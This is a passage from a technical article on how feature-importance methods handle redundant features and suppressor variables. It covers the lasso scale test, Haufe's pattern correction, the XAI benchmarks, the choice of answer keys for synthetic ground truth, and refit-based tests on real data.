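2. Every row satisfies R = (X1 + X2)/√2, so any such sum has the same relation between its three entries.
3. The weights w1, w2 and wR therefore always satisfy wR = (w1 + w2)/√2.
4. Among the equivalent models, only the one with weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0.707 does so.

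The ranking depends on the starting weights, however. If X1 starts with a weight of 1 and the others start at zero, training ends with weights of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.354, which puts R last.

The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights instead. This penalty is 2 for using X1 and X2, 1.71 for the minimum-norm solution, and 1.41 for R alone. The lasso therefore keeps only R and sets the weights of both sources to zero, although the two sources together predict the label just as well.

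### The scale test

Which columns the lasso keeps depends on how each one is scaled. Halving every value of R raises the weight it needs to predict Y alone to 2.83. That is more than the total weight of 2 for X1 and X2, so the lasso now keeps X1 and X2 and drops R.

The table shows the effect of storing the redundant column in different units. The last two columns give the minimum-norm weights, each multiplied by its feature's standard deviation to put them on a common scale.

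| Redundant column | Lasso cost of using it alone | Lasso keeps | X1 and X2, each | Redundant column's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 + X2 | 1 | the sum | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| R | 1.41 | R | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| (X1 + X2)/2 | 2 | no preference | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| R/2 | 2.83 | X1 and X2 | 0.80 | 0.28 |

All four versions contain the same information about the label, so if one loses its top rank when the units change, that rank was an artefact of the penalty.

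To run this test on a real model, you can standardise the columns, fit the model, then halve and double the suspect column, refitting each time with the same penalty. You then compare each weight multiplied by its column's standard deviation across the fits. Standardising removes accidental differences in units, but it isn't enough alone, because giving every column a variance of 1 is also a choice of scale, and here it favours R. The test is no use for ordinary decision trees, because rescaling a column doesn't change which splits are available.

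### When the redundancy is noisy

With R' in the table, the best weights are 1, 1 and 0, so R' ranks last in a fully trained linear model without a penalty. R' can rank first if something keeps the weights small, such as a penalty or stopping training early.

If R' is standardised too, its covariance with the label is 1.26, compared with 1 for each source. The first step of gradient descent from zero is proportional to these covariances, so R' gets the largest weight. Its weight stays the largest until the model explains about 96% of the explainable variance. Learning the last 4% moves the weight from R' to X1 and X2, so someone who stops training early may never see this shift.

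With either ridge or the lasso, R' ranks first until the penalty is weak enough for the model to explain 88% of the explainable variance. Ridge reaches this point at λ = 0.76, and at λ = 0.01 its weights are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.06. If a feature falls in the ranking as the penalty weakens and predictions on new rows improve, its lead came at least partly from the penalty.

### Gradients of neural networks

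A neural network has no single weight for each input, so people often use the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as one input changes. In a linear model, the gradient is the weight. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, note that two variants of the gradient, DeConvNet and guided backpropagation, also reduce to the weights in this case. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a reference row to the row being explained. In a linear model, it gives each feature a score equal to its weight times its difference from the reference value. All these scores depend on which of the equivalent models training produced.

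Part of the argument about gradient descent also applies to nonlinear networks. Each neuron in the first layer has its own weights on X1, X2 and R. Plain gradient descent changes them only by multiples of the data rows, so w1 + w2 − √2·wR keeps its random starting value throughout training. If the network has learned X1 + X2 accurately, its gradient on a real row is therefore

(0.5, 0.5, 0.707) + k(1, 1, −√2).

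The number k would be zero if that combination had started at zero in every neuron. Otherwise, k depends on the random starting weights and the later layers, and can differ from row to row. Small starting weights tend to keep k small and R in first place. The argument fails for Adam, a common training algorithm that scales each weight's step separately. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights during training, gradually removes the random part.

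This calculation doesn't show which redundant columns a network will rely on when the label depends on its inputs in a more complicated way. In image models, *Feature salience* (2026) concludes that visually prominent structure influences explanations more than task information does. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* says that gradient scores can be read as causal effects only under rarely stated assumptions about how the data arose. A large gradient for R is therefore not evidence that changing R would change Y.

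### Suppressors are not redundant features

A feature can also have a large weight because it removes a disturbance from another feature. In the earlier suppressor example, X1 = S + D and X2 = D, where the signal S determines the label and D is unrelated to it. The best weights are 1 and −1, so a ranking by absolute weight places X1 and X2 equally high, although X2 contains no information about the label.

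Suppressors are in one sense the opposite of redundant features. The redundant feature R' explains 1.6 units of variance alone but adds nothing once X1 and X2 are known. The suppressor X2 explains nothing alone, but if S has variance 1 and D has variance 4, it adds 0.8 of the 1 available unit once X1 is known.

A suppressor can even have the largest weight. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two measurement channels. The classes differ only in the first channel, which has a correlation of 0.83 with the label. The best linear classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92 by giving the second channel twice the weight of the first.

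*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) describes a simulation in which patients eat breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Their blood sugar depends on both the meal and the disease, and the amount they eat is independent of diabetes. But among patients with high blood sugar, those who ate a large breakfast are less likely to have diabetes, because the meal already explains the reading. Shapley values therefore count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes, and a careless reader might conclude that it protects against the disease.

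### The pattern correction

Haufe and colleagues' remedy is to reverse the direction of the question. The weights show how to combine the features into a prediction. The pattern shows how strongly each feature reflects that prediction:

pattern = Σw / Var(prediction),

where w is the list of weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. Each entry is the covariance between a feature and the model's prediction, divided by the variance of the prediction. It is also the slope from a regression of that feature on the prediction.

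In the suppressor example, the prediction X1 − X2 equals S, which has variance 1. The covariance of S is 1 with X1 and 0 with X2. The weights of 1 and −1 therefore become a pattern of 1 and 0, which correctly shows that only X1 contains the signal.

Haufe and colleagues tested the correction on 100 simulated data sets, each with 1,000 rows and 64 channels. A disturbance made up 60% of the data and the signal 10%. They measured how strongly the logistic regression scores correlated with the true strength of the signal in each channel.

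| Scores | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|
| weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| weights, lasso penalty | 0.65 |
| weights, ridge penalty | 0.76 |
| patterns from all three models | 0.96 to 0.99 |

The lasso doesn't solve the problem, because a model may need the suppressor to predict well. Calculating each channel's covariance with the label did as well as the patterns, as expected, since the two are proportional for an ordinary least-squares fit.

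The correction does not remove redundant features. In the running example, all the equivalent models make the same predictions and therefore have the same pattern: 0.5 for both X1 and X2, and 0.707 for R. These values happen to equal the minimum-norm weights, but halving R breaks the match. With R' in the table, the best model gives R' a weight of 0, but the pattern entry for R' is still 0.707. The pattern reflects what a feature shares with the prediction, so it can't show whether other columns already supply the same information. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that correlated brain processes remain highlighted together for the same reason.

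The pattern's reliability also depends on how good the model is. If heavy regularisation leaves the weights in the suppressor example at 1 and −0.5, the prediction is S + 0.5D, and the pattern is 1.5 for X1 and 1 for X2. The suppressor gets credit again because the model has removed only half of the disturbance.

Brain researchers use this correction. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, for example, applies it to connections between 400 brain regions and averages the results over 40 splits of the data.

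Another remedy is whitening, which transforms the inputs to make them uncorrelated. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) investigates whether this reduces the influence of suppressors. In the two-column example, the usual symmetric version changes the weights to 0.83 and −0.55, so the second column's weight is still two thirds the size of the first's. Whitening can't turn X1, X2 and an exact R into three uncorrelated columns, because these inputs contain only two columns' worth of variation.

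### Benchmarks with suppressors

Wilming and colleagues turned the suppressor example into a test for many methods. They generated 100 data sets at each of five signal strengths, with 1,000 images of 8 × 8 pixels in each data set. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and an unrelated disturbance in the upper left and upper right. Pixels in the upper right could therefore help a linear classifier only by removing the disturbance.

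The score was the chance that a method ranked a randomly chosen signal pixel above a randomly chosen non-signal pixel, so guessing would give 0.5. With a strong signal, the pattern correction approached 1, while permutation importance and LIME levelled off at about 0.6. LIME fits a simple linear model around one row and reports its weights. Permutation importance gave much more credit to the corner with only the disturbance than to the corner with only the signal.

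This result depends partly on how the ground truth is defined. A pixel counts as important only if it is associated with the label, and for these data the pattern estimates exactly that association. Permutation importance measures how much the model relies on a pixel, so its low score reflects this difference in what is measured as well as any failure of the method.

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extended the test to nonlinear problems. Each data set had 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels, with T- and L-shaped figures on a random background. The researchers compared 16 methods on a linear model and two kinds of neural network. In half of the comparisons with artificial backgrounds, they smoothed the noise so that neighbouring pixels were correlated, which turned background pixels into suppressors. Most methods then located the figures less accurately.

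On smoothed backgrounds, a simple edge detector that ignored the model beat nearly all of the methods in two of the four problems. In one of the two, the shapes moved and rotated, and Clark and colleagues caution that these shapes were unusually easy to see. Explanations could also differ greatly between two networks that both classified the images well. PatternNet, an earlier extension of the pattern correction to neural networks, worked well on the linear problem but less well when the shapes moved.

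The other problem where the edge detector did well was a version of the two-coin example. Each image contained both shapes, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the label depended on whether the two matched in brightness. Each shape was bright equally often in both classes, so no single pixel was associated with the label. The answer key still counted the shapes' pixels as important because of how the images were made. A strict rule that each feature must be associated with the label on its own would have rejected all of them.

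Martin and Haufe make the same objection to scores that consider one feature at a time. Their alternative, cc-Shapley, averages a feature's contribution while setting the other features by intervention instead of observing them. Breakfast then gets no credit for predicting diabetes, while two interacting coins still get credit. But using the method requires knowing which variables cause which, and data alone is usually not enough to determine that.

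### PatternLocal

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces PatternLocal, a method that applies the pattern correction to single predictions of nonlinear models.

1. Fit a linear model that imitates the original model around one row, as LIME does.
2. Give each training row a weight according to how close it is to that row.
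3. Calculate the weighted covariance of each feature with the linear model's output, and divide by the output's variance plus a small penalty.

Their example has two signals, S1 and S2, and a disturbance D. The features are X1 = S1 + D, X2 = S2 − D and X3 = D, and the label is the sign of S1 times S2. The function (X1 − X3)(X2 + X3) equals S1 times S2. Its gradient is S2 for X1, S1 for X2 and S1 − S2 for X3. On a row with S1 = 2 and S2 = −1, the gradients are −1, 2 and 3, so the suppressor X3 ranks first. The correction changes the scores to −1, 2 and 0, up to a common factor.

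That zero depends on the size of the neighbourhood. The derivation assumes that nearby rows have the same covariances as the whole data set, which is approximately true only if the neighbourhood is wide. If all three hidden variables have variance 1 and the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the scores become proportional to −0.25, 0.75 and 0.5, which puts X3 back in second place. In a very small neighbourhood, the features are almost uncorrelated and the correction has almost no effect.

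Gjølbye and colleagues chose the neighbourhood size and other options by running 200 trials for each setting, guided by the true locations of the shapes. Someone with real data wouldn't have those locations. On the XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal clearly beat the other explanation methods on the matching-shapes and moving-shapes problems, but it did no better than the edge detectors when the moving shapes were on smoothed backgrounds.

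They also used brain scans with artificial lesions, including 2,500 for testing. The distance score in the table measures how far the importance would have to move to match the lesions, so lower is better. The other score is the share of importance outside the lesions.

| Method | Distance, all scores | Distance, scores above 0.9 | Outside lesions, all scores | Outside lesions, scores above 0.9 |
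|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 97% | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 97% | 98% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 89% | 54% |

PatternLocal improved on LIME, the method it corrects, but the advantage was small except when only the highest scores counted. Integrated gradients did better than PatternLocal on three of the four measures, although the share of its attribution outside the lesions varied greatly between images when only the highest scores counted. These results support PatternLocal as a correction for LIME more than as the best method overall.

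### When a suppressor deserves its credit

Whether crediting a suppressor is a mistake depends on the question. If the question is which columns the model uses, crediting X2 is correct, because if a fault sets that column to zero, the existing model predicts S + D and its squared error rises from 0 to 4.

Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing a feature's influence on the output can help find faults in a model. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) also accept that a developer may want to list every feature the model uses so they can remove the others. They object to treating that list as evidence about the label.

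It is also unclear what "using" a feature means. In the suppressor example, the model needs X2 to calculate S, but its output is statistically independent of X2. If D changes, X1 and X2 change together and the prediction stays the same. A change in X2 affects the prediction only if someone edits that column and leaves X1 fixed.

This matters in an audit of a hiring model that gives weight to sex. The model may use sex to predict job performance, or to remove a sex-related difference from another measurement. An auditor can't tell which from the weight alone. Comparing the weight with the pattern helps, at least in a well-fitted linear model.

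| Feature and model | Weight | Pattern | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = S + D, in X1 − X2 | 1 | 1 | contains the signal, and the model uses it |
| X2 = D, in X1 − X2 | −1 | 0 | suppressor |
| R', in X1 + X2 | 0 | 0.71 | proxy that the model ignores |
| N, in X1 + X2 | 0 | 0 | noise |

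## Scoring importance methods against synthetic ground truth

In the suppressor benchmarks, a method's score depended on which pixels researchers counted as important. Redundant features cause the same problem for rankings of table columns. Researchers know how they built a synthetic table, but they still have to choose a scoring key, the rule for which columns or scores count as correct.

Suppose the label is the sum of five independent informative features plus noise, and the dataset also contains linear mixtures of the five and some probes. The table below shows scores for four possible top-five lists. Precision is the share of the five listed features that are correct. The last column, v(top five) / v(all), is the share of the explainable variance that the list covers.

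| Top five | Precision, only informative features count | Precision, redundant features count too | Explainable variance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| the five informative features | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| five linearly independent mixtures | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| X1 and four rescaled copies of it | 0.2 | 1 | 20% |
| the sum of all five, then four probes | 0 | 0.2 | 100% |

The list of mixtures gets the worst possible score under one answer key and a perfect score under the other two. As with the equivalent sets of columns in Madelon, the five mixtures together determine all five sources, so no source is missing if we score the mixtures as a group instead of individually.

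Answer keys that count redundant features as correct have gaps too, because copies of a single feature can fill the whole list. Measuring the variance covered reveals the copies but doesn't penalise the four probes in the last row. Reporting the score together with the variance covered catches both problems.

The answer key can also be a computed population value for every column, but the result then depends on which type of importance is the target. The earlier calculation for random mixtures showed that five mixtures may be the right answer for marginal importance. Conditional importance is zero for every useful column in this table, so it can't rank them.

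Computed values also distinguish two kinds of bad result. If a score is far from the computed value of the quantity it is meant to estimate, the method or the model behind it is wrong. If the score is close to that value but the answer key describes a different quantity, the test is mismatched to the method. Assigning importance to a probe is an error under any answer key.

### Keys in current benchmarks

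*Conditional Inference Trees and Forests for Feature Selection* (2026) tests how well methods recover known informative features. One of its designs has 1,000 rows and 50 columns, of which 10 are informative and 20 are redundant. Suppose only the 10 informative columns count as correct. If a method ranks the informative and redundant columns in random order above the remaining 20, its precision in the top ten will average one third.

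*Local MDI+* (2025) introduces a feature-importance score for individual predictions of tree models. Its test picks random columns of a real data set and uses a formula to compute a label from them. Columns in the formula count as 1 and all others as 0, and the test score is the chance that a column marked 1 outranks a column marked 0. Real columns are often correlated, so some columns marked 0 may be good proxies for those marked 1.

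In the running example, with R' and one noise feature in the table, the exact Shapley order is R', then X1 and X2, then N. Because X1 and X2 each rank above N but below R', this correct ranking scores 0.5, no better than guessing. With nine noise features, the same order scores 0.9. Adding noise features can therefore hide the disagreement about R'.

*TabPFN-Wide* (2025) leaves redundant and repeated features out of its test tables. Each table contains 3, 5 or 7 informative features, and a method's score is the share of them that it places in a top list of the same length. This makes the correct answer unambiguous, but the results can't show how a method treats redundant features.

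A more useful precaution is to record which informative features went into each redundant column. *Objective-Induced Bias and Search Dynamics in Multiobjective Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2026) does this and calls the record a lineage. Researchers can use the lineage to check whether a selected set covers every informative feature. The study calls the list of informative features a "naive ground truth", since some redundant columns may be more compact or more predictive than the originals.

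In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) chose an answer key between the extremes. In part of their test, the label depends only on X1, and a second feature, X2, has correlation ρ with X1. The key gives X1 a credit of 1 and X2 a credit of ρ. They trained a decision tree and a random forest on 1,000 rows, limiting both to two levels of splits. Without label noise, both models had perfect accuracy in the three cases below.

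| Correlation ρ | Tree: X1, X2 | Forest: X1, X2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.84, 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.61, 0.39 |
| 1 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.49, 0.51 |

At ρ = 1, the two columns contain the same information. The forest is correct under the ρ key, while the tree has the largest possible error. The tree is correct under a key that follows the formula, but only because it happened to break a tie in favour of X1.

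The forest's 0.16 for X2 at ρ = 0 is a real error, because X2 is then irrelevant in every sense. A likely cause is that the forest considers one random feature at each split and rescales each tree's scores to add up to 1. An eighth of the trees would then split only on X2, and X2 would get a score of 1 in each of them, however little those splits improved the fit.

The ρ key has its own fault, which is that the researchers multiply every credit by the share of labels they flip at random. X1's credit therefore rises from 0.25 when they flip a quarter of the labels to 0.5 when they flip half. But when half the labels are flipped, no feature can predict the label, so every population importance is zero.

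### Two earlier results under different keys

Kamalov and colleagues ran each of four feature-selection methods on ten versions of the logic-circuit data, in which the label is "(X1 and X2) or (X3 and X4)". The methods were a chi-square score, which measures each column's association with the label separately; recursive elimination; a lasso classifier; and extra-trees, a relative of the random forest. The methods had trouble separating relevant features from their negations.

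Kamalov and colleagues judged negations inconsistently. They described the negation in recursive elimination's top four as its only correct selection. For the lasso with 20 rows, they called high-scoring negations an acceptable substitute for the relevant features. Elsewhere they counted high scores for negations as a failure.

In the published ranks for recursive elimination with 50 rows, relevant features filled 6 of the 40 top-four places across ten versions of the data, and negations filled 17. Precision is therefore 15% if only relevant features count and 58% if negations count too. Assuming the negations are in the same order as the originals, no top four contained both a feature and its own negation, so duplicates don't inflate the 58%.

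Irrelevant columns and two scrambled copies of the label filled the other 17 places. Ranking an irrelevant column near the top is an error, though one that is hard to avoid with 100 columns and 50 rows. The scrambled copies are different because each matches the label in 70% of rows, compared with 69% for a relevant feature. The chi-square score measures marginal association, so it should rank the scrambled copies about level with the relevant features.

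*Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data* used another model's explanation as the answer key for its redundant-column experiment, namely the SHAP values from before the researchers added the extra columns. SHAP is supposed to move credit to columns that share the signal, so failing to recover the old values is not in itself an error.

Another experiment in the same paper had a control for the effect of retraining that the redundant-column experiment lacked. The researchers raised the correlation between two informative features from 0 to 0.5, and the SHAP values shrank. When they recalculated the values for the new model with the original data as background, the values almost returned to their original levels. The shrinkage had come from the change in background data, not from what the network had learned.

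The formula behind those labels also shows why coefficients make a poor key. It is

cos(x1²·π/180) − sin(x2·π/180) + x1·x2,

with both features between −1 and 1. The three terms have coefficients of equal size. But over that range the cosine varies by 0.00015, the sine by 0.035 and the product by 2, so the label depends almost entirely on the product.

### Scoring against computed values

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen calculated population importance exactly and scored each method against its own target. They compared six learners: three boosted-tree programs (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), an elastic net, and two tabular foundation models (TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2). Tabular foundation models are neural networks pre-trained on many tables that can predict the missing labels in a new table from its labelled rows, without further training.

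The 48 scenarios combined 200 or 1,000 rows, 10 or 50 features, within-pair correlations of 0, 0.5 or 0.9, and four kinds of label formula. Each scenario had 50 repetitions. The 10-feature scenarios had two signals, one feature that was redundant in Yasenov and Adams-Cohen's sense and formed an averaged pair with the first signal, one proxy for the second signal, and six noise features.

Their formulas give the following exact values for a linear label and a correlation of 0.9.

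| Feature | In the formula | Marginal | Shapley | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| signal with a proxy | yes | 1 | 0.595 | 0.19 |
| its proxy | no | 0.81 | 0.405 | 0 |
| each member of the averaged pair | yes | 0.903 | 0.475 | 0.048 |

They counted a feature as correct if its population value was above zero. The proxy is therefore correct for marginal and Shapley importance but not for conditional importance. They measured marginal importance by training on one feature at a time, conditional importance by LOCO, and Shapley importance by SAGE. They then took as many top-ranked features as there were correct ones and recorded the share that were correct. The table gives the averages for the nonlinear additive label.

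| Learner | Marginal | Conditional | Shapley (10 features only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.942 | 0.896 | 0.914 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.912 | 0.912 | 0.906 |
| XGBoost | 0.774 | 0.903 | 0.901 |
| LightGBM | 0.830 | 0.907 | 0.896 |
| CatBoost | 0.845 | 0.908 | 0.906 |
| Elastic net | 0.549 | 0.517 | 0.485 |

Which learner scores best depends on the target. The foundation models clearly lead on marginal importance but score about the same as the boosted trees on the other two targets. In one difficult setting, with interactions, 1,000 rows, 50 features and a correlation of 0.9, the boosted trees averaged 0.75 for conditional importance, ahead of TabPFN-3 at 0.67 and TabICLv2 at 0.57.

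The boosted trees' low marginal scores reflect real errors, but the experimental set-up probably caused some of those errors. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tuned each boosted model on all the features, then reused its settings, including the number of trees, for single-feature models, which can overfit badly as a result. When labels consist only of interactions, every true marginal importance is exactly zero, yet the absolute values of XGBoost's estimates summed to 6.5 times the label's variance. They acknowledge that tuning the models separately could reduce these gaps.

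The elastic net scored low because a linear model can't learn a curved relationship. With a linear label, it scored above 0.97 for all three targets.

They also compared the order of the features, using a rank correlation that leaves out the noise features. Exact redundancy in the key lowers this score even for a good method, because the two members of an averaged pair tie in the population but their estimates almost never do. With 10 features and the linear label, an otherwise perfect ranking gets 0.95 instead of 1.

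The design can't reproduce an outside feature that ranks first, at least when the label is linear. A proxy with correlation ρ to its signal has a marginal importance of ρ², while each member of an averaged pair has ((1 + ρ)/2)², which is larger whenever ρ is below 1. The proxy also ranks last of the four under the Shapley and conditional targets. R' can overtake X1 and X2 because it combines two sources, but each proxy here follows only one.

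### Changing the key while the scores stay fixed

Raskutti and colleagues isolated the effect of how irrelevance is defined. They generated data in ten ways, each with six structured features and twelve irrelevant ones, and ran a dozen methods with 50, 500 and 5,000 rows. Wherever a method allowed it, they gave it the true formula instead of a fitted model. They then used the same importance scores to calculate the share of each method's total credit that went to irrelevant features under each definition.

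Several results look like failures under one key and are correct under another.

| Result | Where the credit is correct |
|---|---|
| Correlation credits noisy copies that are outside the formula | marginal importance |
| Permutation importance and integrated gradients credit both members of a redundant pair | model reliance, since the formula uses both |
| SAGE credits early links in a causal chain | Shapley importance |
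| The lasso credits a column containing x² + noise when the label depends on x² | usefulness to a linear model |

Other results are errors under any answer key. Correlation missed features whose effect was quadratic, although those features carry information about the label on their own. LOCO should detect features that act only through interactions, but it missed them because the boosted models behind it had not learned the interactions. MinShap gave zero to every feature when the real inputs had close proxies. The real inputs' true values were small but positive, and taking the minimum of many noisy estimates pushed their scores to zero.

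Knockoffs did better with those proxies. This method generates an artificial stand-in for each feature, with the same correlations to the other features but no extra information about the label. A feature counts as important only if it scores higher than its stand-in. The proxies got scores of zero even though they correlated strongly with the label, and the separation improved with more rows.

The redundant pairs are the hardest case to judge. Each pair consists of a standard normal z and a near-copy z + δe, where e is independent noise, and the label contains three times their average. Both members had low LOCO scores because each could replace the other. Estimation error alone gave the twelve irrelevant features scores of about the same size. If all 18 scores were equally large, two thirds of the credit would go to irrelevant features.

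LOCO's low scores for the pairs are accurate. Its error is crediting the irrelevant features, and dividing by the total exaggerates this error because the total is close to zero. Removing both features in a pair together would show a large loss.

The answer key for these pairs is also questionable. Raskutti and colleagues count the original as relevant and the near-copy as irrelevant under the conditional, predictive and causal notions, but the formula uses both equally. The near-copy adds 2.25δ² to the explained variance when the original is already included, while the original adds slightly less, 2.25δ²/(1 + δ²), when the near-copy is already included. An exact conditional method would therefore rank the near-copy just above the original. Changing the near-copy's value would also change the label, so the near-copy isn't causally irrelevant either.

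The lasso scored well against this key because it gave the copies a weight of zero. That score depends partly on the arbitrary choice of which redundant feature to call the copy.

### Attention and SHAP in TabPFN

Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, tested version 2 of TabPFN on data with redundant features. They generated two informative features with *make_classification* and computed up to 128 more columns from them, using nonlinear transformations (squares, products, sines and exponentials) rather than linear mixtures. They then added random columns to bring the total to 512.

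They measured attention, the weight the network gives each column when it processes a table, and summarized it as the ratio of the average attention on the two informative features to the average on the other 510. The table below converts these ratios into the informative features' share of all attention on features, for three variants of the data.

| Data | Share with 2 derived columns | Share with 128 derived columns | AUC with 2 and 128 |
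|---|---|---|---|
| different random seed | 24% | 2.4% | 0.997, 0.997 |
| more clusters per class | 22% | 7.7% | 0.985, 0.984 |
| classes closer together | 37% | 4.2% | 0.875, 0.873 |

The informative features lost most of their share of attention, but predictions hardly changed. Part of that loss is unavoidable. If TabPFN's attention were split equally among the 130 useful columns, with none on the random ones, the two informative features would together get 1.5%. They got more than that in all three variants, so on average they still received more attention than the derived columns.

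Hu and Ghelichi compared the network's attention with two ideal patterns. The first gave substantial weight only to the two informative features, while the second gave the derived columns as much weight as the informative ones. With many derived columns, the actual attention was closer to the second pattern. The same network therefore seems to attend to the wrong features when judged by the first pattern, but seems fairly accurate when judged by the second.

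SHAP gave a similar result. With eight derived columns, one informative feature stayed in first place and the other fell out of the top two, so precision in the top two is 0.5 if only informative features count as correct. Hu and Ghelichi warn that such competition can make it hard to identify the true causal variables. Their warning is right in general, but their data contain no causal features, because the generator chooses the label first.

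I'd call this a mismatch rather than an error, because many of the derived columns are good substitutes. For example, Hu and Ghelichi apply an exponential to values from −3 to 3, which keeps every distinction between them. A square loses the sign, so a squared column with high credit would need a closer look. Attention weights are also weaker evidence than SHAP values, because a column can receive attention without affecting the prediction much.

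### What these tests leave out

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen used only normally distributed features, and their SAGE calculation used the true distribution of the missing features given the known ones. Estimating that distribution from real data would add error that their scores don't include. Raskutti and colleagues removed another source of error by giving many methods the true formula.

Another advantage of synthetic data is that the number of features to select is known. In the linear example with a correlation of 0.9, each member of the averaged pair explains only 2% more of the label's variance once the other columns are known. A method that must return the three best features can still find both. Someone with real data who drops every feature below 5% would lose both, though together they explain 39%.

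The three 2026 experiments, by Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, Raskutti and colleagues, and Hu and Ghelichi, test pairs, chains and nonlinear transformations. The largest gap is that none includes a redundant column like R, a linear mixture of several independent sources that can exceed each of them in importance because it combines them.

The set-up recommended in the section on synthetic data fills this gap and also separates errors from mismatches. When the table contains R', exact Shapley values rank X3 first, R' second and X1 or X2 third, so informative-only precision in the top three is two thirds. When D' replaces R', the same method's precision should be 1. This difference is correct for a Shapley method. A method that targets conditional importance should have a precision of 1 on both tables, so a drop when R' is present indicates an error in the method or its fitted model.

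## Testing whether a top-ranked redundant feature matters in real data

In real data, the correct feature importances aren't known in advance, but anyone who can retrain the model can find out what a redundant feature contributes. This involves removing chosen columns, retraining, and comparing how much worse the predictions become. The test needs four refits, a joint shuffle, several random seeds and two control columns.

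### Finding the group

The first step is to find the columns that share information with the suspect feature. The code that built the table is the best place to look for formulas linking them. If no formulas are known, each feature can be regressed on all the others, and the features with clearly nonzero weights are the related ones. For example, regressing R on X1, X2 and N gives weights of 0.71, 0.71 and 0. Taking logarithms first turns products and ratios into sums. Clustering by rank correlation, as in scikit-learn's tumour example, is quicker but can miss sums.

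*LUCID* (2026) offers two checks on a proposed group. The first measures how well the features outside the group predict its members, on average. The second measures how much those predictions improve when the rest of the group is added. For the complete group of X1, X2 and R, the values are 0 and 1. Leaving X2 out of the group changes them to 0.25 and 0.75, because X2 alone explains half of R's variance and none of X1's. If the first value is well above zero, the group may be missing a member, and removing the group would then understate how much the shared signal matters.

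Groups shouldn't overlap either. *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* (2026) tested three groups that shared some predictive features but also had features of their own. The method trained many small models on random subsets of rows and features, then used the models that contained none of a group's features to estimate the effect of removing that group. Because of the shared features, the same models were used for all three groups, so the groups got identical scores.

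### Four refits

1. Train on the suspect feature alone, and compare the result with a model that has no features.
2. Train on everything except the suspect feature.
3. Train on everything except its sources, with the suspect feature still in the table. If the sources are unknown, remove the rest of its group.
4. Train on everything except the whole group.

Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) present *xplainfi*, an R package that can run all of these tests. They consider the single-feature refit rarely useful, because simpler statistics also measure how one feature relates to the label. It is still worth running for a redundant feature, because it shows how much signal the feature has picked up from other features in a form this learner can use.

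With unlimited data and a flexible learner, the running example gives these results, out of 2 units of explainable variance.

| Refit | R in the table | R' in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Explained by the redundant feature alone | 2 | 1.6 |
| Lost without the redundant feature | 0 | 0 |
| Lost without X1 and X2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Lost without all three | 2 | 2 |

Removing the sources is what separates R from R'. R can replace X1 and X2 completely, while R' loses a fifth of the signal.

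**Dropping exactly redundant features one at a time makes all of them look useless.** Removing X1, X2 or R alone causes a loss of zero, which equals the feature's conditional importance. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) notes that a feature can score this low no matter how strongly the original model used it. Each zero holds only while the other two columns remain. Once R is gone, removing X1 causes a loss of 1.

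*Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) calls the near-zero scores "correlation bias" and proposes estimating what the loss would be if the feature were independent of the others. This doesn't help with R, because *Feature Importance* (2023) shows that under perfect correlation any confidence interval for this quantity is infinitely wide. It concludes that the data don't determine the feature's importance, which is more useful than a score of zero to someone who wants a separate score for X1 in a table that also contains R.

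Removing features in pairs catches some cases. *iLOCO* (2025) adds the losses from removing each feature alone, then subtracts the loss from removing both. A strongly negative result indicates two important features that can replace each other. In the running example, the result is −1 for X1 and R but 0 for X1 and X2, because R can still replace both. With more mixtures, testing pairs fails altogether. In a table with five sources and 15 exact mixtures, any 15 of the 20 columns can usually be removed without loss, so only the group refit shows that they matter.

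Removing a redundant feature can hurt a model's performance even if the feature holds no new information. The feature may just present existing information in a form the model can use more easily, as a precomputed sum does for a tree that would otherwise have to approximate it with many small splits. Repeating the refit with more training rows, or with a learner that can add columns itself, tests this. If the drop in performance shrinks, the feature's form was at least part of the reason.

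### The joint shuffle, seeds and controls

The next test is a grouped permutation on held-out rows, which measures how much the existing model relies on the group. Its result can differ widely from that of the group refit, which measures whether other columns could replace the group after retraining.

Every refit needs several random seeds, because two retrained models may differ by more than the effect of the column. The test rows should stay the same across refits. When Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on tumour data and changed the test rows each time, 162 of the 435 pairs of features had an unstable order, compared with 102 when the test rows were fixed. Varying the training rows as well shows how the result depends on the sample, but ordinary confidence intervals are then too narrow because the training sets overlap. Burk and colleagues' package includes a correction for this.

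As a quick test for two features in the same group, Caraker and colleagues suggest training five models, dividing the mean difference between the features' scores by its standard error, and trusting the order if the result exceeds 1.96. This test is too lenient because it checks whether the average scores differ, and a single model can still reverse the order. By their formula, when the result is exactly 1.96, a new model reverses the order 19% of the time if the test used five models and 35% if it used 25.

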